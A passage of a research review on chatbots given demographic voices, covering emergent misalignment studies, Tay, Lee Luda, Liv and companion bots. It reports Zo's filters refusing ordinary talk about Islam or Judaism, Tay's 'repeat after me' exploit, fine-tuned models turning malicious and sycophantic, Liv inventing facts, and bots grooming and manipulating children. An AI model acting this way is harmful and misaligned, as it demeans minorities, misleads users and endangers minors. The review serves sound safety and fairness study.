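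The inferred-speaker argument extends from prompts to training. If a developer fine-tunes a model on helpful answers in African American English (AAE), the examples fit a knowledgeable assistant who writes AAE, but they may also fit a stereotyped character who happens to be helpful on those topics. The model may be less likely to learn the first character, because AAE is so rare in training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, tend to give AAE lower scores. That the model would learn the stereotyped character is only a prediction, and it depends on how varied the developer's examples are.

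The strength of the effect also depends on the model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two small open models fine-tuned only on old bird names gave answers that fit the period of those names at most 10% of the time.

### Swearing with the facts held constant

Bird names are vocabulary, but they also suggest when the speaker lived. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), an experiment posted on a forum, comes closer to changing style alone. Llama 3.1 8B described random Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote the descriptions with frequent swearing and the same facts. Two models screened out rewrites that had become hostile or speculative, leaving about 2,000.

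The author trained one copy of Llama on the answers rewritten with swearing and another on the originals. Both copies then answered general questions from the insecure-code experiment, such as what they would wish for. An automatic judge scored the answers, and the author read the 75 it rated worst from the copy trained on swearing. Only 10 of these were clearly malicious, and another 2 were selfish. The copy trained on the originals gave no malicious answers.

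Most of the 75 answers sounded like a person who swears a lot. When a user complained of boredom, the model rudely asked what was boring so that it could help. Some answers differed in much more than vocabulary. One expressed a wish for help tracking down a woman who had left the speaker, and described her in crude sexual terms. Others proposed extreme redistribution of wealth. The training text was encyclopedia entries with added swearing, which contained no speaker like the bitter ex-boyfriend, so the model seems to have inferred a character from the language.

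This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a style can also teach a model content, but it is limited. The study tested one small model and found few malicious answers. The author did most of the reading, and relatives checked ten of the judgements. The screening may also have missed some attitude in the rewrites.

The automatic judge gave 10 out of 100 to a harmless but sweary description of the Svalbard seed vault. The author switched to another judge and instructed it to accept profanity, but it still marked down gruff answers. Another forum post, *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, describes a model trained on fiction that answered serious questions in a fiction-like style. An automatic judge counted those answers as misaligned. Toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake with AAE. Anyone who uses an automatic judge to evaluate a model fine-tuned on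 a dialect could therefore find harm that isn't there.

### Economics answers and country music

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether ordinary-looking examples can shift a model's politics. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and named no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the resulting models about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and holidays.

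A judge model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score moved from the original GPT-4.1's on subjects the training examples did not cover.

| Training examples | Number | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
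| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The results were almost the same with judges from three other model families and in a test where the model chose between two options. The shift was much smaller on real opinion-poll questions, where a score of partisan lean went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

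The experiment with music is closer to a group voice. The researchers wrote 100 questions about music, such as a request for a song for a long drive. One set of answers expressed a preference for country, which they chose to evoke a conservative, working-class American, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentioned policy, but training on them shifted the model's politics in the expected directions.

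The researchers also asked 85 leading questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28, and the country-fan model scored 0.65. Liking country music doesn't commit anyone to hard-right politics, so the model had applied a stereotype about its listeners.

Ideology does not explain all of this. The model trained on right-leaning economics also scored higher on a matching set of questions about hard-left views, rising from 0.11 to 0.31. Fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to go along with leading questions in either direction.

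The shifts became smaller when the researchers rewrote the economics and music answers in ChatGPT's usual style, which suggests that a distinctive voice adds to the effect. They also rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of "a polished wellness publication". After training on these, a model's score for challenging dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The judge rated the model 0.48 more credulous about health, but also 0.27 more credulous on the control questions, so the judge was probably reacting partly to the tone.

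Putting five training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt shifted it almost as far on economics as fine-tuning did, but usually less far on other subjects. A developer could use such prompts before fine-tuning to preview the direction in which a model will shift, though they would underestimate the distance. Mixing an equal amount of general assistant data into the training set only partly reduced the shift. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one still differed significantly from the original in 2 of 10 subject areas.

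Reading the training data is a weak safeguard. All of these sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 training sets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time. Many of the sets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary ones may be easier to predict. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a real product, in which Anthropic found that a set of business-skills examples had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

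### Whether the model takes on a persona

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue that it strengthens a character the model had already learned. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and training on each field produced broadly malicious behaviour.

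They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to see what the training had changed. One feature that became more active, which they called the "toxic persona", also responded strongly to pre-training text quoting morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

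On this account, a model learns many characters during pre-training. A reckless character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character and makes its other behaviour more likely too. The change was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the malicious answers, and a similar amount of good health advice worked almost as well. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that features of the ordinary assistant counteract the bad behaviour.

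In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful behaviour spreads to requests that resemble the training examples. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. For 822 requests, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer requests always got more evil answers.

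That figure overstates how predictable the behaviour is for any single request, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 requests and used the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. For three of the four training sets, the closest requests also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended requests leave more room for a bad answer. The insecure-code set had no such pattern, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

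Their other experiments provide stronger evidence. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They also tested whether one internal direction controls the bad behaviour in every model. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

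The direct comparison with personas is less convincing. When Li and colleagues told four models to be evil, they found almost no average correlation between distance and evil (−0.08), compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the models differed widely. In Olmo 3.1, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 the correlation with the evil prompt was positive (0.69).

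The two accounts can both be partly right, since a character might come out most strongly on requests like those that taught it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI changed a feature and saw the behaviour change, which is good evidence that the feature matters in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that no single feature or direction explains every case. Graham and colleagues also reported, in a conference poster, that their models seemed to adopt specific personas that depended on details of the data, and that the mechanism remains unknown. For example, a model trained to praise classical music like a snobbish professor leaned right on some subjects and left on others.

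If training a model to speak in a group's voice strengthens a character, stereotypes could appear on any subject. If similarity to the training examples matters most, stereotypes should appear mainly in conversations like those examples, and tests on other subjects would miss them. A companion bot trained on chats would be at risk either way, because most of its users' conversations resemble its training examples.

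### Refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also change how readily a model refuses dangerous requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on the same 1,000 questions and answers in nine languages. Some of the resulting models complied with harmful requests more often than before, while others refused more often. The result depended on the model, the training language and the language of the request, and it did not correspond to changes in general ability. A company that adapts a model for another country therefore learns little from checking the model's refusals only in English.

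Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that training a model on harmless requests for lists or poems made it less likely to refuse harmful requests in the same style. Adding a small number of safety examples in that style preserved the refusals. By analogy, a developer who trains a model on a dialect should include refusals written in that dialect, although lists and poems are very different from dialects.

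### Training on a group's own writing

Some developers fine-tune a model to represent a group's opinions as well as its style. This should in theory correct the bias towards outsiders' descriptions, because the model learns from members. Williams and colleagues tested this idea with OpinionGPT, whose adapters learned from Reddit forums for particular groups. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey to compare the adapters with persona prompts on the same small model, Phi-3, for ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and older people.

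Fine-tuning brought the models' answers closer to people's real answers for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompts did for eight of them. It also increased the variety of answers within each group, while persona prompts reduced it. But the adapters often overshot, making groups look more divided than they are. They did less well on older people and people from the Middle East, perhaps because few people in these groups write on Reddit.

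The adapters lost some of the links between opinions. For each pair of questions, Williams and colleagues calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then measured how closely the pattern of these links matched the survey's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| | Persona prompts | Fine-tuning | Two halves of the real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
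| Links between questions | 0.158 | 0.090 | 0.999 |
| Links between broad topics | 0.240 | −0.018 | 0.997 |

Neither method came close to the real pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did worse because each group has its own adapter, so the groups can diverge, while persona prompts all use the same model. The links are calculated from the averages of only ten groups, some of which overlap, and do not show whether opinions fit together within a single person.

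Training a model on survey answers doesn't guarantee realistic variety either. Ziaei tested two models trained this way, and both still gave answers that were too uniform.

### Keeping a style and dropping the harm

If the training examples combine a style the developer wants with content the developer doesn't, inoculation prompting may help the model learn the style without the content. During training, the developer adds an explicit instruction to produce the bad behaviour. The model can then associate the behaviour with the instruction, and should behave better once the developer removes the instruction.

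O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used about 18,000 examples of risky advice on money, medicine and extreme sports, with the assistant's answers rewritten in German, in Shakespearean English, as poetry and in capital letters. They compared ordinary inoculation prompting with a new method that first trains the model on many documents describing AI systems as misbehaving only in a special mode with an invented name. The model is then trained on the harmful examples in that mode.

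After the new treatment, a 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice in an average of 21% of cases outside the special mode, compared with 49% for a model not given the documents. On wider tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The treated model still used the styles it had learned, but it used poetry and capital letters less than a model trained with ordinary inoculation prompting. That model also gave risky advice less often and did about as well on the wider tests, so the extra documents brought little benefit over the ordinary method.

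The separation was incomplete. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented name, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The new method also did not work consistently on a smaller model from the same family.

These results show that a model can keep a style while losing much of the accompanying harm. They don't show whether the style contributed to the harm, because the researchers had put the harm in the examples. Inoculation also requires developers to know what they want to prevent, as Betley and colleagues point out. A developer could add an instruction asking for stereotypes about a group, but would first have to anticipate which ones the model might learn.

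### The real speech of living groups

Very little of this research involves the way a living demographic group speaks. Old bird names and Shakespearean English don't belong to any living group that could be stereotyped or object to a poor imitation. Swearing and country music are closer, but people from many groups swear and listen to country music.

*There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, by the researcher who ran the profanity experiment, proposes two further experiments, fine-tuning models on answers in AAE and on answers that imitate autistic people's communication. One aim was to test whether a model trained on AAE becomes "more Black overall", for example by recommending Tyler Perry's films more often. No results from either experiment appear to have been published.

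Most existing work on training with dialects has other aims. Barnhart and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues studied how training affects a model's judgements of AAE, not what it writes in AAE. Kou and colleagues trained a small model to answer in dialect and counted dialect features, but did not count stereotypes.

*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* put the same requests to Qwen2.5-14B in standard English and AAE, and found almost no difference in how well the model behaved. It then tested a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice in standard English, which behaved better on most requests when the user wrote in AAE. This fits the argument by Li and colleagues, since AAE requests resemble the training examples less. But the experiment used only a few requests, which a chatbot had translated into AAE, and some of them showed the opposite effect.

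A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether fine-tuning a model on a dialect also teaches it stereotypes. Speakers of the dialect could write helpful answers on many subjects, then rewrite them in the standard variety. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on each set, ask both copies about subjects outside the training examples, and have speakers judge the answers for stereotypes. If the dialect copy's answers contained more stereotypes across several training runs, the dialect would be the likely cause, because everything else in the training would be the same.

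## Chatbots built to sound young or Black: Tay, Lee Luda and Liv

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory consists of detailed accounts of failures. Three of the best known involve Microsoft's Tay, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda and Meta's Liv. In each case, the harm could have come from the chatbot's voice, the data behind it, hostile users or missing filters.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had designed it to mimic how 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. Tay's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, explained that people of this age were the main users of mobile chat services in the US. It said Tay's language came from anonymised public data, which the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and from material by a staff that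 included improvisational comedians.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check before they appeared. Some praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or wished death on feminists.

Hostile users caused much of this. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that a few hours after the launch, a post on the message board 4chan urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay also had a function that made it repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search of Tay's tweets showed many of the nastiest were produced this way. Tay's youthful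 voice can't explain those tweets, since a bot with any other voice would have repeated the same words.

Other offensive tweets were not copies. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum attributes this reply to what Tay learned from the trolls. It could also have come from the original training data, which Microsoft described only in general terms.

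Tay also contradicted itself. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now". If it had adopted a bigoted character, as some models seem to do after fine-tuning, its opinions should have been more consistent.

In its apology, which Hobson quotes, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It said it had tested Tay under many conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. Microsoft took full responsibility but did not identify the vulnerability, which Hobson takes to be the repeat function.

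Critics blamed Tay's design. New America points out that Microsoft had given Tay prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after police put him in a chokehold. So the developers had expected some sensitive topics, but had not protected Tay against users who wanted to make it offensive.

Another chatbot company, Pandorabots, did have such protection. Its bots could remember details within a conversation, but a person had to approve anything a bot would go on to use with everyone. Its chief executive told Quartz, in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, that 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. The company had an interest in promoting its own product, but the safeguard would have blocked the main way for trolls to teach a bot new abuse.

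### Similar voices without the same failure

Microsoft had been running XiaoIce, a chatbot with a young female voice, in China since May 2014. Microsoft reported that XiaoIce had about 40 million users when Tay failed. It had not had a failure like Tay's, so a young voice alone does not make a chatbot abusive.

XiaoIce's developers chose its age and sex partly to avoid abuse. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the developers collected conversations by millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so the developers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl. But this doesn't show that young women were more polite than other users, because if most people who used the chat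 services were young women, most of the polite ones would be too.

XiaoIce also learned from its users, and by 2018 it took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. But its developers kept only replies that suited the character, and removed inappropriate content and personal information. Learning from users is therefore not enough to explain Tay's failure either.

Censorship is another possible explanation for the difference. Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who argues that Chinese users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts, and that censors delete much of what could corrupt a bot. Microsoft confirmed to Lui that it filtered "a range of topics" in XiaoIce, but did not name them (*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, 2016). The two bots used different languages and platforms and operated under different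 laws, so comparing them cannot show which of these protections mattered most.

XiaoIce had failures of a different kind. Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017) reports that the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from the messaging service QQ after a screenshot showed the chatbot telling users that its dream was to go to America, a remark that would cause little trouble in most countries.

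XiaoIce's design also contains a stereotype. Its developers wanted the girl to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate", and knowledgeable but self-effacing. These traits don't follow from the fact that polite users were mostly young women. In one sample conversation, a user remarks that XiaoIce always answers within seconds, and it replies, "For you, I'd like to do everything." The devoted, modest girl is a flattering stereotype of a kind that also appears in prompting experiments, and it caused no scandal.

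Zo, which Microsoft released a few months after withdrawing Tay, is the closest comparison to Tay. It also sounded like a teenage girl, but it had heavy filters. A Quartz reporter tested it for over a year and found that it answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy, but refused to talk about religion when the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim". It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted normally about church.

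Zo was far less abusive than Tay, which suggests that the voice was not the main problem. But Microsoft changed more than the filters, and trolls may have lost interest. Shah reports in *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* that the filters also failed to stop Zo from calling the Qur'an "very violent."

The filters themselves caused harm, because a Jewish or Muslim teenager could not mention ordinary parts of life without being rebuffed. Zo's teenage voice probably made this worse. If a user persisted with a forbidden topic, Zo could end the conversation with "im better than u bye", which is more hurtful than a neutral refusal. Quartz also noted that Zo acted annoyed when asked to solve maths problems, as a stereotypical teenage girl would.

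### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. More than 750,000 people used it in about three weeks. Over 80% of them were teenagers, according to Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reports that its natural tone and command of internet slang impressed users at first.

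Lee Luda's slang came from real people's messages. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that Scatter Lab had trained the bot on messages from KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app, which people had submitted to two other Scatter Lab apps. One of these, Science of Love, estimated how much affection partners felt for each other. Scatter Lab then built a separate database of about 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which the bot chose its replies.

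Press reports give different sizes for the training set. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) gave 10 billion conversations, while Lee gave 100 billion messages. The regulator's figure, in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, was about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, so 10 billion is a rounded version and 100 billion is wrong. The error may come from translation, because Korean speakers count large numbers in units of 100 million, and 10 billion is "100" of those units. The regulator's figure is about 15,700 messages per user, which is plausible for couples who text every day, while 100 billion would require about 167,000 per user.

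Lee Luda soon produced hostile remarks. It called lesbians "creepy" and, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*, wrote that it "hated" Black people. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that it answered a question about being disabled with "They inevitably have to die." Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service in January 2021.

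### Real messages and weak filters

Because Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of real messages, young women probably wrote its hostile words. Building a model from a group's own writing may keep out outsiders' stereotypes, but Lee Luda shows that it can also bring in members' prejudice against other groups. The head of another Korean company, Kakao Games, defended the bot, saying it was not to blame for reflecting young people's prejudices.

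But the bot's answers were not representative of young women's opinions. If only one in 10,000 of the messages were bigoted, the database would still contain 10,000 bigoted messages. Choosing replies from a database can even create prejudice that no writer intended. Suppose a woman once wrote "ugh, creepy, I hate them" about cockroaches. That message would become bigoted if the software used it to answer a question about lesbians.

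This also explains why Scatter Lab's filters failed. The company had blocked the hateful expressions it found during testing, but a word like "disgusting" is harmless in most conversations and becomes hateful only as a reply to certain questions. A filter therefore has to check the question and the reply together. The chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, acknowledged that filtering keywords could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

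Hostile users contributed less to Luda's problems than to Tay's. Some shared advice on drawing Luda into sexual conversations, including a post titled "How to make Luda a sex slave". But the bot made several of its worst remarks in reply to simple questions about what it thought of a group.

The choice of character may have attracted the sexual abuse. The entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong argued that women of that age are common targets of harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had considered this would have chosen a different age and gender. If so, giving a bot the voice of a group can cause harm by changing how users behave, even when the bot's output is harmless. This explanation is plausible, but Scatter Lab had no male or older version of the bot for comparison.

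### The privacy ruling and the planned return

Using real messages also exposed the people who wrote them. According to Kim (2021), the bot's answers included names, addresses and bank account numbers. On 28 April 2021, the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. It was the first time the commission had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

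The commission ruled that mentioning "new service development" in the two apps' terms did not secure explicit consent, because users could not have guessed that Scatter Lab would build a chatbot from their messages. It also found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, although the company had claimed to have removed names and numbers. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages, containing 22 people's first names, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had collected data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

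The penalty was for misusing personal data, not for hate speech. Around 400 people also sued the company over their data, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment that is under appeal.

By August 2021, Scatter Lab was preparing a second version (Chae, 2021, *Lee Lu-da 2.0*). It had promised to add newly discovered hateful expressions to its filters, make its consent procedures clearer and improve how its software handled sensitive content. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that the company was also working to restrict use by children under 14. The consent and age rules directly address the commission's findings. Adding expressions to the filters does less to address hate speech, for the reason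 the chief executive had given.

### Liv

Liv failed without leaked messages or an organised attack. Meta introduced 28 AI characters on Instagram and Facebook in September 2023. Liv's profile described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller" and showed AI-generated pictures of her family and of a clothing drive that never took place. The characters attracted little interest until late December 2024, when a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected many more AI accounts on its platforms. People then found Liv and began posting their conversations with it.

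The columnist Karen Attiah published the best-known conversation with Liv in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025). Liv opened by calling Attiah "gorgeous" and inviting her to "spill the tea" (share gossip). When Attiah asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned soul food, Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and "my mom's fried chicken and collard greens". When asked about its white heritage, it mentioned corned beef, cabbage and pierogies.

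Attiah's questions invited a list of traditions, so it is not surprising that Liv mentioned food and holidays. But the answer about fried chicken did not fit the character, because Liv had already described its mother as white, with Irish and Polish ancestry, and its father as African American. The model seems to have added a common stereotype about Black families without accounting for whose cooking it was describing.

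Liv's backstory also varied. It told Attiah, who is Black, that it had one Black parent and one white parent. It told other users that it was Ethiopian and Italian, and it told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home and picked up African American English from its wife. When Attiah asked about this, Liv replied that its makers had given it tools to guess a user's demographics from their language.

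A simpler explanation is that Meta's instructions left out Liv's parents, so the model made up new ones in each conversation. If it chose at random among three equally likely backstories, two users would get different ones two thirds of the time, whatever their race. Testing whether Liv adapted its race to the user would have required many conversations that opened with the same questions and differed only in the signs of the user's race.

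Liv's statements about its makers are also not reliable evidence about them. It wrote that the team consisted of ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and that a "Dr. Rachel Kim" had led it. A language model's output is not a reliable source on who built it, and the model can make up a team just as it can make up a mother. Attiah's questions also became more leading, and Liv's answers tended to agree with them. It wrote "My existence currently perpetuates harm" after she asked why anyone should use a bot whose concept was "inaccurate and disrespectful". Attiah warned readers not to take its answers as fact.

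Meta deleted the characters on 3 January 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the reason was a bug that stopped users from blocking them (*Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar*, 2025). The company did not present the deletion as a response to the complaints about race.

### The charge of digital blackface

In 19th-century minstrel shows, white American performers darkened their faces to play caricatures of Black people, a practice known as blackface. Attiah defines digital blackface as the adoption of Black speech, images and stereotypes online by people who are not Black. Black academics had been warning about it for more than a decade. Users accused Meta of it too, and one, quoted in Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"*, called Liv "digital Blackface on steroids".

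One criticism of Liv is that the imitation was bad. Better instructions, or Black writers working on the character, might have removed the fried chicken and fixed the backstory. A more convincing Liv would not have resolved another criticism, which is about who benefits. Meta wanted its characters to keep people engaged, and Attiah contrasts this with the low pay of Black creators.

Liv also presented itself as a Black mother with a wife, children and charity work. The experiments on imitated AAE did not test chatbots that claim such an identity, so their finding that few speakers object on principle may not apply to Liv.

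One possible defence of Liv is that novelists and screenwriters invent characters of other races, and that a company offering only white characters would also deserve criticism. Attiah replies that writers' characters have a consistent story, while Liv became whatever seemed likely to hold the user's attention. This is a good objection to Liv, but it leaves open whether a consistent character created by Black writers would be acceptable.

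### What the cases show about the voice

| Chatbot | Source of the voice | Main sources of harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public data and comedians' lines | Organised abuse by users and a function that repeated it | Withdrawal, then a successor with blocked topics |
| Lee Luda | Private messages by women in their twenties | Hostile and personal messages in the data, and weak filters | Suspension, with new filters, consent procedures and age limits promised |
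| Liv | Probably a written description of the character | The identity Meta chose, stereotyped details and an unstable backstory | Deletion |

The chatbot's voice most clearly caused the problem in Liv's case, because people objected to a company speaking as a Black woman. Lee Luda got both its youthful style and its prejudice from the same messages, so Scatter Lab could not easily have copied the style without risking the prejudice. There is only weak evidence that Tay's voice caused its problems.

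None of the three companies released an otherwise identical bot with a neutral voice, so nobody knows how many of the same problems it would have had. There are also no figures for how often the bots' replies were harmful. If one in 1,000 of Tay's tweets had been abusive, there would have been 96 abusive tweets, enough for a week of headlines. People also share the most shocking replies, and journalists have little reason to report on a chatbot that uses slang and offends no one. Chae's interview about the new Lee Luda includes the remark that for some users the bot was "the only friend that loved them".

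Screenshots are also a poor way to find stereotypes that are expressed politely. XiaoIce, which played a devoted 18-year-old girl, reached more people than the other bots combined, but her character drew far less criticism than Tay's tweets.

Companies could measure the effect of a chatbot's voice. Zhou and colleagues routinely gave different versions of XiaoIce to different users and compared how long conversations lasted and how many people stayed active. The same kind of test could compare a youthful voice with a neutral one and count abusive replies, stereotypes and complaints.

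## Companion bots used by teenagers

Microsoft and Scatter Lab chose the young voices of their chatbots, Tay and Lee Luda. On today's companion platforms, users write most of the characters, some of which sound like a friend of the user's own age. Researchers, campaigners and state governments have recorded considerable harm to teenagers from such bots. Very little of their evidence isolates the effect of the voice, and some of it suggests other causes.

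A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to seek an AI friend. In the United States, a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents about technology, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion.

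Estimates of how many teenagers use companion bots depend on what counts as a companion. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, count ChatGPT as a companion when a teenager uses it to talk about their day or share feelings. By that definition, about three quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used one.

### How users make a character

Character.AI, one of the largest companion platforms, lets anyone make a character by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the form, which requires a name and a greeting that serves as the bot's opening message. The creator can also add a tagline, a description and a longer "definition", which can include sample dialogue. The platform gives all this to a language model, which writes the character's replies.

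A creator might enter the name "Jay", the description "16, your best friend, hates homework" and the greeting "yoo where have u been". The model then has to continue the chat as someone who would write that greeting, even though the creator has not asked for slang or bad advice. Sample dialogue gives the model more evidence of how the character would talk and act.

The effect of a teenage voice is hard to separate from the effects of a character's other traits. The prompt in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion bots, uses a single instruction to tell the model to maintain the character's "identity, relationship, personality, and speaking style." If a bot behaves badly under such a prompt, the cause may be that it is playing a jealous boyfriend, for example, rather than that it sounds 17 years old.

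Kieserman and colleagues analysed 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters on Character.AI. They found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% set up an imbalance of power and 22% had some connection with violence. Only 344 characters stated an age, and 21% of those (about 72, or 5% of all the characters analysed) included someone aged 13 to 17. Others, such as the school bullies, may be teenagers even though their descriptions give no age. These figures describe what creators wanted and don't measure what the bots wrote.

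### Adults posing as children

For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults working for the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They spent about 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI bots and counted 669 harmful replies.

| Kind of harm | Harmful replies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
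| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

That is about one harmful reply every four and a half minutes, which doesn't show what share of all replies were harmful. The adults picked characters likely to appeal to each child and, after 15 minutes, dropped the 24 that gave only perfunctory answers. They also raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. Because of these choices, an ordinary chat would probably contain less harm.

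The bot played an adult in every grooming conversation, so teenage characters cannot explain grooming, the largest category. Some of these adults were only 18 or 21, however, and may have sounded young.

Some of the other harm did come from characters closer to the child's age. A bot playing Gwen Stacy, a teenage or young adult superhero, gave a lonely 14-year-old tips on hiding a phone at school so they could keep talking, as a real friend might. But a bot can also encourage secrecy without sounding like a classmate. One playing an autism therapist praised a 13-year-old's plan to lie to her parents and visit an adult man she had met online.

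### Simulated teenagers

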